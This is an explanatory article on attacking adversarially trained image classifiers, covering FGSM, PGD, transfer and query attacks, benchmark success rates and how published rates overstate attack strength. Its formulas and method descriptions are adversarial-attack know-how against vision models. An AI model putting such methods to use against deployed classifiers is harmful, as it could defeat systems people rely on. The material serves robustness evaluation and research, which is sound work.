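# Attacking adversarially trained image classifiers: why attacks that defeat standard models fail, and how robustness is tested

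## What does it mean to attack an adversarially trained classifier?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the most probable class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice could change the classifier's answer, and it named such altered images "adversarial examples". It also reported that an adversarial example computed on one network often fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers or trained on different images.

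Many defences against adversarial attacks have been proposed, but most did not last. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on images altered to fool it, has held up best. It helps a good deal but does not solve the problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision. Attacking an adversarially trained classifier means the same thing as attacking any other, and the attacker can use the same methods, but they work less often.

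### How far a pixel may move

Write the image as a long list of numbers $x$, its correct class as $y$, and the change as a second list $\delta$ of the same length. The altered image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it any class other than $y$ while the change stays within a limit:

$$\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

The limit $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that the classifier must have classified the unaltered image correctly, because otherwise the attack has achieved nothing.

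The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that expresses the size of the whole list of changes as a single number. Under the L-infinity norm, the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single value. Under the L2 norm, it is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers divide these by 255 to get values from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124, a shift of up to about 1.6% of the full range. The attacker can change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by this much at the same time.

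An L2 budget works differently because all the changes to a picture share it. CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels per picture and three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could use it all to change one value by half its range, or spread it over all 3,072 values at about 2.3/255 each.

These budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters what the picture shows. Neither norm closely matches human eyesight, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges, and an attacker outside the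 laboratory need not respect any norm. Resisting small perturbations is therefore a minimum requirement for a secure classifier.

### Two attacks that follow the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a shift of 1.6% can matter, using a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker can move each value by at most $\epsilon$, the score rises most when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ values and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, so larger images allow larger shifts even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an $\epsilon$ of 4/255 can shift the score by about 2,361 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same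 size shifts the score far less because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that over short distances they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. The gradient takes the place of the weights. The resulting attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

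Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $L$ is the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. The sign function keeps only whether each of these rates is positive or negative, so FGSM moves every pixel value by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss, in a single step. With a generous budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got an undefended network to misread 89.4% of altered images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

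A single step relies on the slope at $x$ holding good all the way to the edge of the budget. Often it doesn't. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and measures the slope afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size, normally a fraction of $\epsilon$. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ clips any value more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to the edge of the allowed range. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is equivalent to minimizing the loss with its sign reversed. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the run from several such points.

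PGD needs few steps to defeat a standard model. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet50, a widely used network, on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. The median image was misclassified after three steps, when no pixel value could have changed by more than 3/255. Against defended models, most successful attacks also succeed early, but a few take thousands of steps.

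### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that goal with a harder one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part of the formula is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation of a picture that raises the loss most. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over pictures and labels from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer part is the search for weights that make the average small. If the worst-case loss on a picture is low enough, no allowed perturbation, however it was produced, can change the classifier's answer.

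In each step of adversarial training, the training procedure takes a small batch of images and perturbs each one by starting at a random point within the budget and running a few steps of PGD against the current network. It then computes the loss on the perturbed images instead of the originals, keeping the original correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. Because this changes the network, the procedure computes a new perturbation each time an image reappears. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so each weight update required seven extra forward and backward passes through the network.

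PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly, so theory does not fully justify the method. Danskin's theorem implies that training on the true worst case lowers the worst-case loss, but its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks. The evidence for the method is mostly experimental. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and PGD runs from many random starting points reached similar loss values, so it seemed unlikely that a gradient-based search could easily find a much worse perturbation.

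A classifier's robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used to train it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, a network trained on FGSM images overfits to the narrow family of perturbations that FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD.

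Their PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10 classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 45.8%. A model counts as robust if it keeps a substantial share of its accuracy under strong attack, where a standard model keeps almost none. It can still get more than half of the attacked pictures wrong, as this one did.

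### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD both need a gradient, and computing one requires access to a network's weights. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) distinguishes three situations by what the attacker can access.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's architecture, weights and gradients, so they can run PGD directly on it.

In a query attack, the attacker can submit images to the target and see the outputs, but cannot see inside it. The attacker can still use the outputs to estimate a slope. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) turned one method for doing this into an attack. The method nudges all the pixel values up or down in a random pattern, then nudges them in the opposite pattern, and compares the two outputs. The difference gives the slope along that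 direction. Averaging over many random patterns gives a rough gradient, but takes a great many queries.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, another network with open weights, without querying the target. The attacker then applies the perturbation to the target, hoping that both networks make the same mistake. Query and transfer attacks are both usually called "black-box" attacks.

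The attacker's access to the network can matter more than the attack algorithm. Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD against their CIFAR-10 network twice, with the same perturbation budget. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, but only to 86.0% when it used gradients from a copy of the network trained only on natural images.

A white-box attacker is the right assumption for testing, even though companies seldom publish the weights of the systems they most want to protect. A claim of robustness covers every perturbation within the budget, however it is found, and a tester with the gradients is more likely to find one that disproves the claim.

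### Why a failed attack proves little

Researchers commonly score the outcome in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds, though papers differ on whether to count images the model already misclassified. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly both without perturbation and under *every* perturbation within the budget.

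The first depends on both the attack and the model, and anybody can measure it by running the attack. The second depends only on the model, but it is very hard to measure because it covers every permitted version of a photograph. Under a budget of 4/255, a pixel value away from the ends of its range has nine whole-number settings. With 150,528 values to set, the number of permitted versions of a single photograph has more than 143,000 digits, which is far too many to try. There is probably no shortcut that always works, either. *Reluplex* (2017), which presents an exact method for checking networks, notes that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, meaning that the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with the size of the problem in the worst case. Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with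 a single layer.

Researchers therefore run attacks and count the survivors. When an attack finds an adversarial example, the matter is settled for that image: the model is not robust there. When it fails, there may be no adversarial example, or there may be one that the attack missed. The share of images that survive is thus an upper bound on robust accuracy. A stronger attack can pull the bound down towards the truth, but no attack can show that the bound has arrived. (Mathematical certificates approach from the other side and guarantee a minimum, but the minimum is often far too low to be informative.)

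Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly. A weak attack fools it on 3 of them, which shows that its robust accuracy on this set is at most 97%. A strong attack on the same model then fools it on 44, which lowers the bound to 56%. The 97% was a valid upper bound, but it would have badly misled anyone who read it as an estimate. Robust accuracy may be even lower than 56%. If the weak attack's 3 images are not among the 44, the bound is 53%, and a third attack might lower it again.

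In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet50 on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. A transfer attack called LGV succeeded on 2.92% of images. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as a standard robustness test, succeeded on 43.84%. The LGV figure is good evidence of how well LGV works against this classifier, but almost worthless as evidence of the classifier's robustness.

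A more sophisticated attack that fails can mislead in the same way. PGD with a fixed step sometimes returns to a perturbation it has already tried, and then repeats the same loop forever. Doldo and colleagues stop the run at that point to save time, which loses nothing because the run would never have succeeded. But this shows only that one run fails, and a different starting point or loss function might still produce a successful attack.

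Uesato and colleagues use "obscurity" to mean the gap between a model's true worst-case performance and its performance under a given attack. In some published defences, this gap accounted for almost all of the apparent robustness. PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its original style of test, but less than 10% when they attacked it with a method that needs no gradients. Mądry's adversarial training, for which they started from 47%, showed no comparable drop. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing.

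LGV is a strong attack by the usual standard, unlike the attacks above, which are too weak to expose a bad defence. Djilani and colleagues found that, on a standard ResNet50 with a budget of 4/255, LGV succeeded on about 90% of images, while BASES, an attack that combines surrogates with queries to the target, succeeded on 81%. On the adversarially trained ResNet50 with the same budget, the rates were 2.9% and 2.8%, so LGV's lead shrank from about nine percentage points to 0.1. These results raise the question of why success on standard models is such a poor predictor of success on robust ones.

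## How far does the success of black-box attacks fall against adversarial training?

The gap was visible from the start. The transfer test lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network by only 1.3 percentage points. Other researchers later designed much better transfer attacks, and some tried them on adversarially trained models. Djilani and colleagues summarize a few of the results. MI-FGSM fooled standard models more than 70% of the time and adversarially trained ones less than 16% of the time. A successor that also resized the images at random exceeded 80% on standard models and 40% on adversarially trained ones.

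Rates like these are hard to interpret because "adversarially trained" covers very different models. The term includes networks trained on FGSM images, which may have no resistance to PGD, as well as networks trained on PGD images. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 attacks against the same two models to get comparable numbers.

Both models were ResNet50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, so architecture could not explain any difference in their results. Each attack ran three times, with different random seeds, on the same 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The attacks were untargeted, meaning any wrong class counted as a success.

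Nine of the 13 were pure transfer attacks, which computed their perturbations on a WideResNet50-2, a wider version of the target's architecture with about 2.7 times as many parameters. Two others, BASES and TREMBA, combined surrogates with queries, while Square and SignFlip used queries alone. Every surrogate had standard training. The experiment therefore models an attacker who has a model with a similar architecture to the target's, but who doesn't know that the target is adversarially trained or ignores it.

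### How the attacks work

A transfer attack that simply runs PGD on the surrogate often fails because PGD overfits to the surrogate, raising its loss by exploiting details that the target doesn't share. Most newer transfer attacks are designed to make the perturbation depend less on those details.

MI-FGSM does this with momentum. Instead of following only the latest gradient, it keeps a running total:

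$$g_t = \mu\, g_{t-1} + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\|_1}$$

The division scales each gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, and $\mu$ sets the weight of earlier gradients. The attack then moves the image a fixed step in the direction of $\operatorname{sign}(g_t)$. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, then −1, then 2, in some small unit. PGD would move that value up, then down, then up. With $\mu = 1$, the setting in this experiment, the running total is 3, 2 and 4, so MI-FGSM moves it up all three times. Two refinements, VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM, also take gradients at five random points near the current image to steady the direction.

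Three attacks transform the image or its gradient instead. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing some of the gradients, so that the perturbation cannot depend on the exact position of each pixel. TI-FGSM blurs the gradient, here with a 15 × 15 filter, to make perturbations that still work when the image shifts slightly. The blur approximates averaging over many shifted copies of the image. Admix blends a small portion of other photographs into the image, keeps the original label, and combines the gradients from several blends.

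Ghost and LGV also vary the surrogate. Ghost multiplies the network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, by random factors between 0.78 and 1.22, so each step of the attack uses a slightly different network without extra training. LGV ("large geometric vicinity") trains the surrogate for five more epochs (passes through the training data) at a high learning rate and saves eight sets of weights per epoch. The attack then uses the resulting 40 networks. The ninth transfer attack, UAP, is much cruder, since it looks for a single perturbation that will work on most images.

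BASES uses ten surrogates with different architectures and gives each a weight $w_i$. It runs PGD to find a perturbation that makes the weighted sum of their losses large:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\, L_i(x+\delta, y)$$

BASES then submits the altered image to the target, uses the returned scores to adjust the weights, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. It needs few queries because it searches over only ten weights, while a direct search would cover 150,528 pixel values. TREMBA also searches a smaller space, the inputs to a trained generator network.

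Square doesn't use a surrogate. It picks a square patch of the image at random, shifts the values inside it up or down by the full budget, and uses the target's scores to decide whether to keep the change. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues point out in *Square Attack* that the method is immune to gradient masking because it doesn't use gradients. In gradient masking, a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. SignFlip uses only the target's predicted class, not its scores. It starts with a perturbation that already fools the target, then repeatedly shrinks it and flips the signs of a few randomly chosen entries. In this experiment, both attacks could make up to 1,000 queries per image.

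### Success rates on the two models

With a budget of 4/255, LGV, TREMBA and BASES each fooled the standard model on more than 80% of images, but no attack reached a 17% success rate on the adversarially trained model. The eleven surrogate-based attacks all stayed below 4% on that model, so any higher rate must have come from Square or SignFlip. Djilani and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger budgets, and the table gives the surrogate-based attacks' success rates (%) on the standard and robust ResNet50.

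| Attack | Standard, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77 | 1.53 | 77.33 | 3.53 | 88.79 | 10.52 |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.79 | 1.66 | 87.59 | 3.97 | 94.79 | 12.74 |
| VNI-FGSM | 68.00 | 1.85 | 90.10 | 4.09 | 96.94 | 13.21 |
| DI-FGSM | 71.31 | 1.94 | 87.07 | 4.18 | 94.55 | 12.11 |
| TI-FGSM | 43.59 | 2.30 | 66.35 | 4.68 | 83.53 | 15.61 |
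| Admix | 77.90 | 2.54 | 93.04 | 4.68 | 98.28 | 14.24 |
| UAP | 8.89 | 0.98 | 25.70 | 2.37 | 70.78 | 9.93 |
| Ghost | 64.53 | 1.68 | 83.87 | 3.59 | 94.40 | 11.27 |
| LGV | 90.11 | 1.33 | 98.07 | 5.25 | 99.66 | 15.16 |
| BASES | 81.08 | 2.83 | 96.06 | 5.09 | 99.56 | 13.76 |
| TREMBA | 89.56 | 3.56 | 99.45 | 9.52 | 99.84 | 32.67 |

(For Admix on the standard model at 4/255, the paper gives 77.90% in one place and 99.95% in another. The lower figure is more plausible, because Admix reached only 98.28% with four times the budget.)

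At 4/255, MI-FGSM succeeded about 38 times as often on the standard model as on the robust one, and LGV about 68 times as often. Of the eleven attacks, LGV ranked first on the standard model but tenth on the robust one. TI-FGSM rose from tenth to fourth because the others lost more, not because it had become a strong attack.

The differences between attacks also nearly disappeared. The best and worst of the eleven were 81 percentage points apart on the standard model but only 2.6 points apart on the robust one, or at most 130 of the 5,000 photographs. Changing the random seed barely affected the robust rates, with standard deviations of about 0.1 points or less, but this only measures the attack's randomness on the same photographs. A new sample of 5,000 photographs would typically change a rate of 2.5% by about 0.2 points, so Admix's lead over TI-FGSM on the robust model may be due to chance.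 TREMBA's lead over LGV is small but probably real.

More computation helped the attacks much less against the robust model than against the standard one. For each image, MI-FGSM evaluated a network about 10 times, Admix about 150, BASES about 2,000 and TREMBA about 4,000. Going from MI-FGSM to TREMBA raised the success rate by almost 32 percentage points on the standard model but only two on the robust one.

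The choice of standard surrogate also made little difference, except for LGV. In a second experiment, Djilani and colleagues replaced the WideResNet50-2 with a standard ResNet50, so that the surrogate and the robust target had the same architecture. LGV's success rate on the robust model rose from 1.33% to 2.92%, while the other transfer attacks' rates changed by about half a point at most. LGV had been 1.5 points behind BASES on the robust model with the WideResNet50-2, but was almost level with it when using the ResNet50.

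LGV's figures also changed between versions of the paper. Its success rate on the standard ResNet50 rose from below 40% in an earlier version to 90.11% in the revised one. In the second experiment, its rate on the robust ResNet50 rose only from 1.72% to 2.92%, so the attack remained almost as ineffective against that model as before.

### What a larger perturbation budget buys

At double the budget, 8/255, TREMBA's success rate against the robust model was 9.52%, and the other ten attacks in the table stayed below 6%. At 16/255, TREMBA reached 32.67% and the other ten ranged from about 10% to 16%.

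These are large relative increases. LGV's success rate at 16/255 was more than eleven times its rate at 4/255. But 16/255 is a large budget, four times what RobustBench sets for ImageNet. It lets an attacker change a red value of 120 to anything from 104 to 136. Even with this budget, all eleven attacks did worse on the robust model than TI-FGSM, one of the weakest, did on the standard model at 4/255.

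The robust model has many adversarial examples at 16/255, so a shortage of them cannot explain the low success rates there. AutoAttack had already fooled it on 43.84% of images at 4/255, and all of those perturbations also fit within 16/255. Ten of the eleven attacks succeeded on less than half that share of images, even though they were allowed perturbations four times as large.

Square and SignFlip seem to do better at 16/255. Djilani and colleagues name them and TREMBA as the only attacks to exceed 20% success there against models with ordinary adversarial training. They suggest that such training doesn't change a model's decision boundary enough to stop these attacks. (The decision boundary is the set of images at which the model's answer switches from one class to another.) This fits how Square and SignFlip work, because both probe the target's own boundary rather than relying on a surrogate's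 boundary being in the same place.

How much better Square does is unclear. The paper reports a success rate of 79%, which one passage ties to a budget of 16/255 with twice the usual queries, but the summary of the experiment seems to give it as Square's rate on the standard model at 4/255. If 79% is the rate on the robust model at 16/255, then Square, a random search that uses no gradients, did more than twice as well there as any surrogate-based attack in the table. If it is the rate on the standard model, it doesn't show how well Square works against adversarial training. Either way, the limit of 17% at 4/255 applies to Square too.

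### What more iterations and queries buy

An attack might also fail because it stops too soon. Djilani and colleagues first tested this at 4/255 by giving BASES and TREMBA four times as much computation. When they raised the number of PGD steps in each round of BASES from 10 to 40, its success rate on the robust model fell from 2.83% to 2.56%. When they raised the number of TREMBA's search iterations from 200 to 800, its success rate rose from 3.56% to 5.24%. With the original amount of computation, both attacks had fooled the standard model on more than 80% of images.

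They then moved to a perturbation budget of 16/255, where the attacks had more room to improve, and gave the transfer attacks two and five times as many iterations. With five times as many, LGV's success rate rose from 99.66% to 99.97% on the standard model and from 15.16% to 16.39% on the robust one. The extra iterations added 1.2 percentage points on the robust model, whereas raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 had added almost 14.

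Other attacks gained similarly little from more iterations. With a standard ResNet50 as the surrogate, using five times the iterations raised the success rate against the robust ResNet50 from 11.24% to 13.27% for MI-FGSM, from 17.95% to 20.32% for TI-FGSM and from 11.46% to 14.02% for Ghost. Ghost's gain of about 2.6 points was the largest of any transfer attack. LGV did slightly better with twice the iterations (17.20%) than with five times (16.98%), and UAP did not change.

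Against stronger defences, more iterations could even lower an attack's success rate. Of the nine robust models in the study, Swin-L, an adversarially trained transformer, ranked highest on the RobustBench leaderboard. With five times as many iterations, Admix's success rate on Swin-L at 16/255 fell from 5.12% to 4.43%, and VMI-FGSM's fell from 5.07% to 4.64%. These drops are small, but they are consistent with the extra steps mostly fitting the perturbation more closely to the surrogate. A transfer attack receives no feedback from the target, so the attacker can't tell when extra iterations are reducing its success.

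Queries do provide that feedback, but extra queries helped TREMBA much more than BASES. Doubling the queries at 16/255 raised TREMBA's success on the robust ResNet50 from 32.67% to 37.78%, but raised BASES's only from 13.76% to 14.05%, possibly because BASES can only reweight its ten surrogates. If no mixture of these standard models produces a perturbation that works on the robust target, BASES will not find one with more queries.

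These tests make it unlikely that the surrogate-based attacks failed at 4/255 only because they had too little computation. The attacks might still do better if tuned for a robust target. Djilani and colleagues kept most settings at the defaults in the published code, and the attacks' designers had largely developed them against standard models.

### What other benchmarks add

Two other benchmarks address some of the same questions. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, 2023) implemented many more attacks, 29 that use queries and 30 that transfer, and ran 14,950 evaluations. It is designed to compare attacks across different data, model architectures, perturbation budgets and defences, and it concluded that researchers still need to better understand how these factors affect success. In the experiments on the two ResNet50 models, changing only the defence cut LGV's success rate from 90% to 1%, and then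 changing only the budget raised it to 15%.

*TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) evaluated attacks that, like BASES, combine several surrogates. Its 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use varied pairings of surrogates and targets, including some robust targets. The existing attacks failed to generalize to the harder settings, and refining the perturbation with queries brought "little to no benefit", contrary to earlier papers' claims.

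This agrees with the poor result of BASES on the robust ResNet50, where it beat Admix by only 0.3 percentage points. BASES uses queries and ten surrogates, while Admix uses no queries and one surrogate, so comparing their success rates doesn't isolate the effect of the queries. Brau included baseline attacks without query-based refinement, which makes it possible to judge that effect separately.

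Cox and Bunzel (2025) call transferability "generally high" in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, which proposes a method for estimating risk but reports no experiments of its own. Drawing on earlier research, they say that adversarial training may not remove the similarities between models that make transfer possible. Their description fits the standard ResNet50, which most of these transfer attacks fooled more than half the time. For the adversarially trained ResNet50 at the same budget, it would overstate the risk from these attacks by a factor of at least nine, and usually 30 or more.

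Cox and Bunzel recommend testing a model with at least one surrogate that closely resembles it and at least one that doesn't, judging resemblance by how the two networks represent the same images internally. The experiment on the two ResNet50 models used surrogates with different architectures, but all of them were standard models. Its success rates of 1% to 4% therefore apply only to attacks from standard surrogates, and an attacker with a robust surrogate can do better.

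## How do published success rates overstate an attack's strength?

An attack's published success rate depends heavily on what its testers count as a success. Djilani and colleagues ran MI-FGSM against an adversarially trained ResNet50, with a standard ResNet50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, and succeeded on 11.24% of images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.6% for the same attack, surrogate architecture and budget against a different adversarially trained model. The second model was probably no easier to fool. It seems to have misclassified more than a third of the photographs before they were altered, and the 40.6% includes those errors.

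Wang and colleagues reviewed over a hundred transfer attacks and compared them under the same conditions. By default, they computed each perturbation on a standard ResNet-50 in ten steps of 1.6/255. They tested 1,000 altered photographs on 13 models. Eight were standard networks, including that ResNet-50, and five had defences. Three of the defences clean the image before classifying it, one (randomized smoothing) takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, and one is adversarial training.

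The benchmark makes it much easier to compare transfer attacks, but its figures are a poor guide to how well any of them works against adversarially trained models.

### Clean mistakes counted as successes

Wang and colleagues define an attack's success rate as the share of altered images that the target model misclassifies. An image that the model misclassified before the attack and still misclassifies afterwards therefore counts as a success. This inflates the rate only slightly for a standard model that classifies almost every unaltered image correctly, but more for adversarially trained models, which usually make more mistakes on unaltered images.

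I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random starting point, succeeded 36.5% of the time on VGG-16, an older standard network, 7.5% on ViT, a standard transformer, and 39.7% on the adversarially trained model. Taken at face value, these rates would mean that the adversarially trained model is about five times as easy to fool as the undefended ViT.

A simple correction removes the clean mistakes. Let $a$ be the reported rate, $c$ the model's error rate on clean images, and $s$ the share of correctly classified images that the attack fools. If every clean mistake is still a mistake after the attack, then

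$$a = c + (1-c)\,s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Wang and colleagues don't give $c$ for their adversarially trained model. They cite *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) as its source, which reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by using a single FGSM step from a random starting point. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attack papers, lists a clean error of 44.38% for an ImageNet model from the same work. That figure can't be right for these 1,000 photographs, because the model's error under attack was lower, at 39.7%.

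The difference probably comes from the photographs. They appear to be a set that Google Brain prepared for a 2017 competition. The organisers labelled new images with a pretrained classifier and then checked the labels by hand, which favours images that a standard classifier classifies correctly. The set is therefore likely to be easier than ImageNet's own test images.

The benchmark does give an upper bound on the clean error rate $c$. If the images the model misclassifies without an attack stay misclassified under attack, no attack can score below $c$. The lowest untargeted score on this model was 38.4%, from a generator-based attack called ADA, so $c$ is at most 38.4%. The table assumes $c$ is 38% and applies the correction to six attacks (all figures in %).

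| Attack | VGG-16, reported | Adversarially trained, reported | Adversarially trained, corrected | Average over 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 39.7 | 2.7 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 40.6 | 4.2 | 38.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 41.9 | 6.3 | 52.7 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 49.0 | 17.7 | 70.6 |
| GRA | 84.6 | 49.7 | 18.9 | 67.9 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 47.6 | 15.5 | 77.5 |

Under this assumption, the model misclassified 380 of the 1,000 photographs before the I-FGSM attack and 397 after it. I-FGSM therefore fooled the model on 17 of the 620 photographs it had classified correctly, or 2.7%. MEF, which searches for perturbations that still work when slightly changed, fooled it on 96 of the 620. The correction lowers both attacks' success rates but raises the ratio of MEF's rate to I-FGSM's from 1.2 to almost six.

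The true clean error could be lower than 38%. At 30%, the corrected rates would be 13.9% for I-FGSM and 25.1% for MEF. But the spread of the results suggests that $c$ is close to its ceiling. Of the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, 16 scored between 39.7% and 42.0% on the adversarially trained model, although the same 16 ranged from 36.5% to 74.2% on VGG-16. A large block of clean mistakes, common to every attack, would produce this pattern. (So would a group of photographs so close to the decision boundary that almost any perturbation tips them over, which is why the pattern doesn't settle the matter.)

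The assumption that clean mistakes stay mistakes is reasonable for an untargeted attack, which pushes the image away from its correct class, but it won't hold for every photograph. If the perturbation corrected 10 of the 380 clean mistakes, I-FGSM must have fooled the model on 27 other photographs to reach 397 errors, and its true success rate would be 4.4%. The formula therefore gives a minimum success rate when $c$ is known. Researchers can avoid the problem by attacking only photographs that the target model classifies correctly, or at least by publishing the clean error. Fenaux and Kerschbaum often found that papers had done neither, and had to take clean error rates from other papers.

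Djilani and colleagues use a different definition, under which an attack succeeds when it changes the model's answer. This excludes mistakes on clean images that the attack leaves unchanged but, read literally, it counts an image that moves from one wrong class to another. Suppose a model misclassifies 38 of 100 clean images. An attack fools it on 2 more and changes 6 of the 38 wrong answers to other wrong answers. The success rate is 40% by Wang and colleagues' definition and 8% by the changed-answer definition, but the attack fooled the model on only 2 of the 62 images it had classified correctly, or 3.2%. Counting changes between wrong classes may be one reason why the corrected figure for MI-FGSM, 4.2%, is below the 11.24% that Djilani and colleagues found. The two experiments also used different target models and photographs.

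Fenaux and Kerschbaum object to the raw success rate because it gives higher scores to attacks on models that already perform badly. They propose a score of $a^2 - c^2$, which is zero when the attack adds no errors. This score is harder to interpret than the corrected rate and doesn't fully solve the problem. Raising a model's error from $c = 10\%$ to $a = 20\%$ scores 0.03, while raising it from 40% to 50% scores 0.09, so the same number of newly fooled images produces three times the score on the worse model.

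The correction also lowers the success rates of white-box attacks. Fenaux and Kerschbaum report an average success rate of 68.5% for ACG, a white-box attack, on five defended ImageNet models, and they conclude that white-box attacks mostly break such models. But the five models misclassified between 32% and 47% of images without any attack. ACG fooled them on about 48% of the images they had classified correctly. On one of them, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the correction lowers the rate from 64.7% to 44.9%, which is close to the 43.84% that Djilani and colleagues got with AutoAttack on a model of that kind.

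### Why targeted attacks score almost zero

Mistakes on clean images hardly affect the results of targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model predicts the wrong class chosen in advance. With 1,000 classes, a mistake on a clean image will rarely match the chosen class.

Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps instead of ten. L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations to apply at each step, made VGG-16 give the chosen class on 80.5% of photographs. On the adversarially trained model it managed 0.2%. Almost every other targeted attack scored between 0.0% and 0.3% there. (The exception, OPS, scored 45.2% there but only 19.7% on VGG-16, an unusual result that needs checking.)

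The near-zero targeted rates show that an attack can do well against a standard network and still almost never force a chosen answer from a robust one. They don't show that untargeted rates are also close to zero, because causing any mistake is much easier than forcing a particular answer. L2T's untargeted rate on the adversarially trained model was 48.6%, or about 17% after the correction.

### Averages over mostly undefended models

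The benchmark summarizes each attack by its average success rate over all 13 models. One of the 13 is the surrogate, on which the attack is white-box and nearly always works. Excluding the surrogate lowers I-FGSM's average from 27.7% to 21.7%. The adversarially trained model counts the same as any other, so fooling it on every photograph would have raised I-FGSM's average by less than five percentage points.

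The attack with the highest average success rate also may not be the strongest against a robust model. Among the gradient-based attacks, MEF has the highest average but ranks fourth on the adversarially trained model, behind GRA, PGN and GAA.

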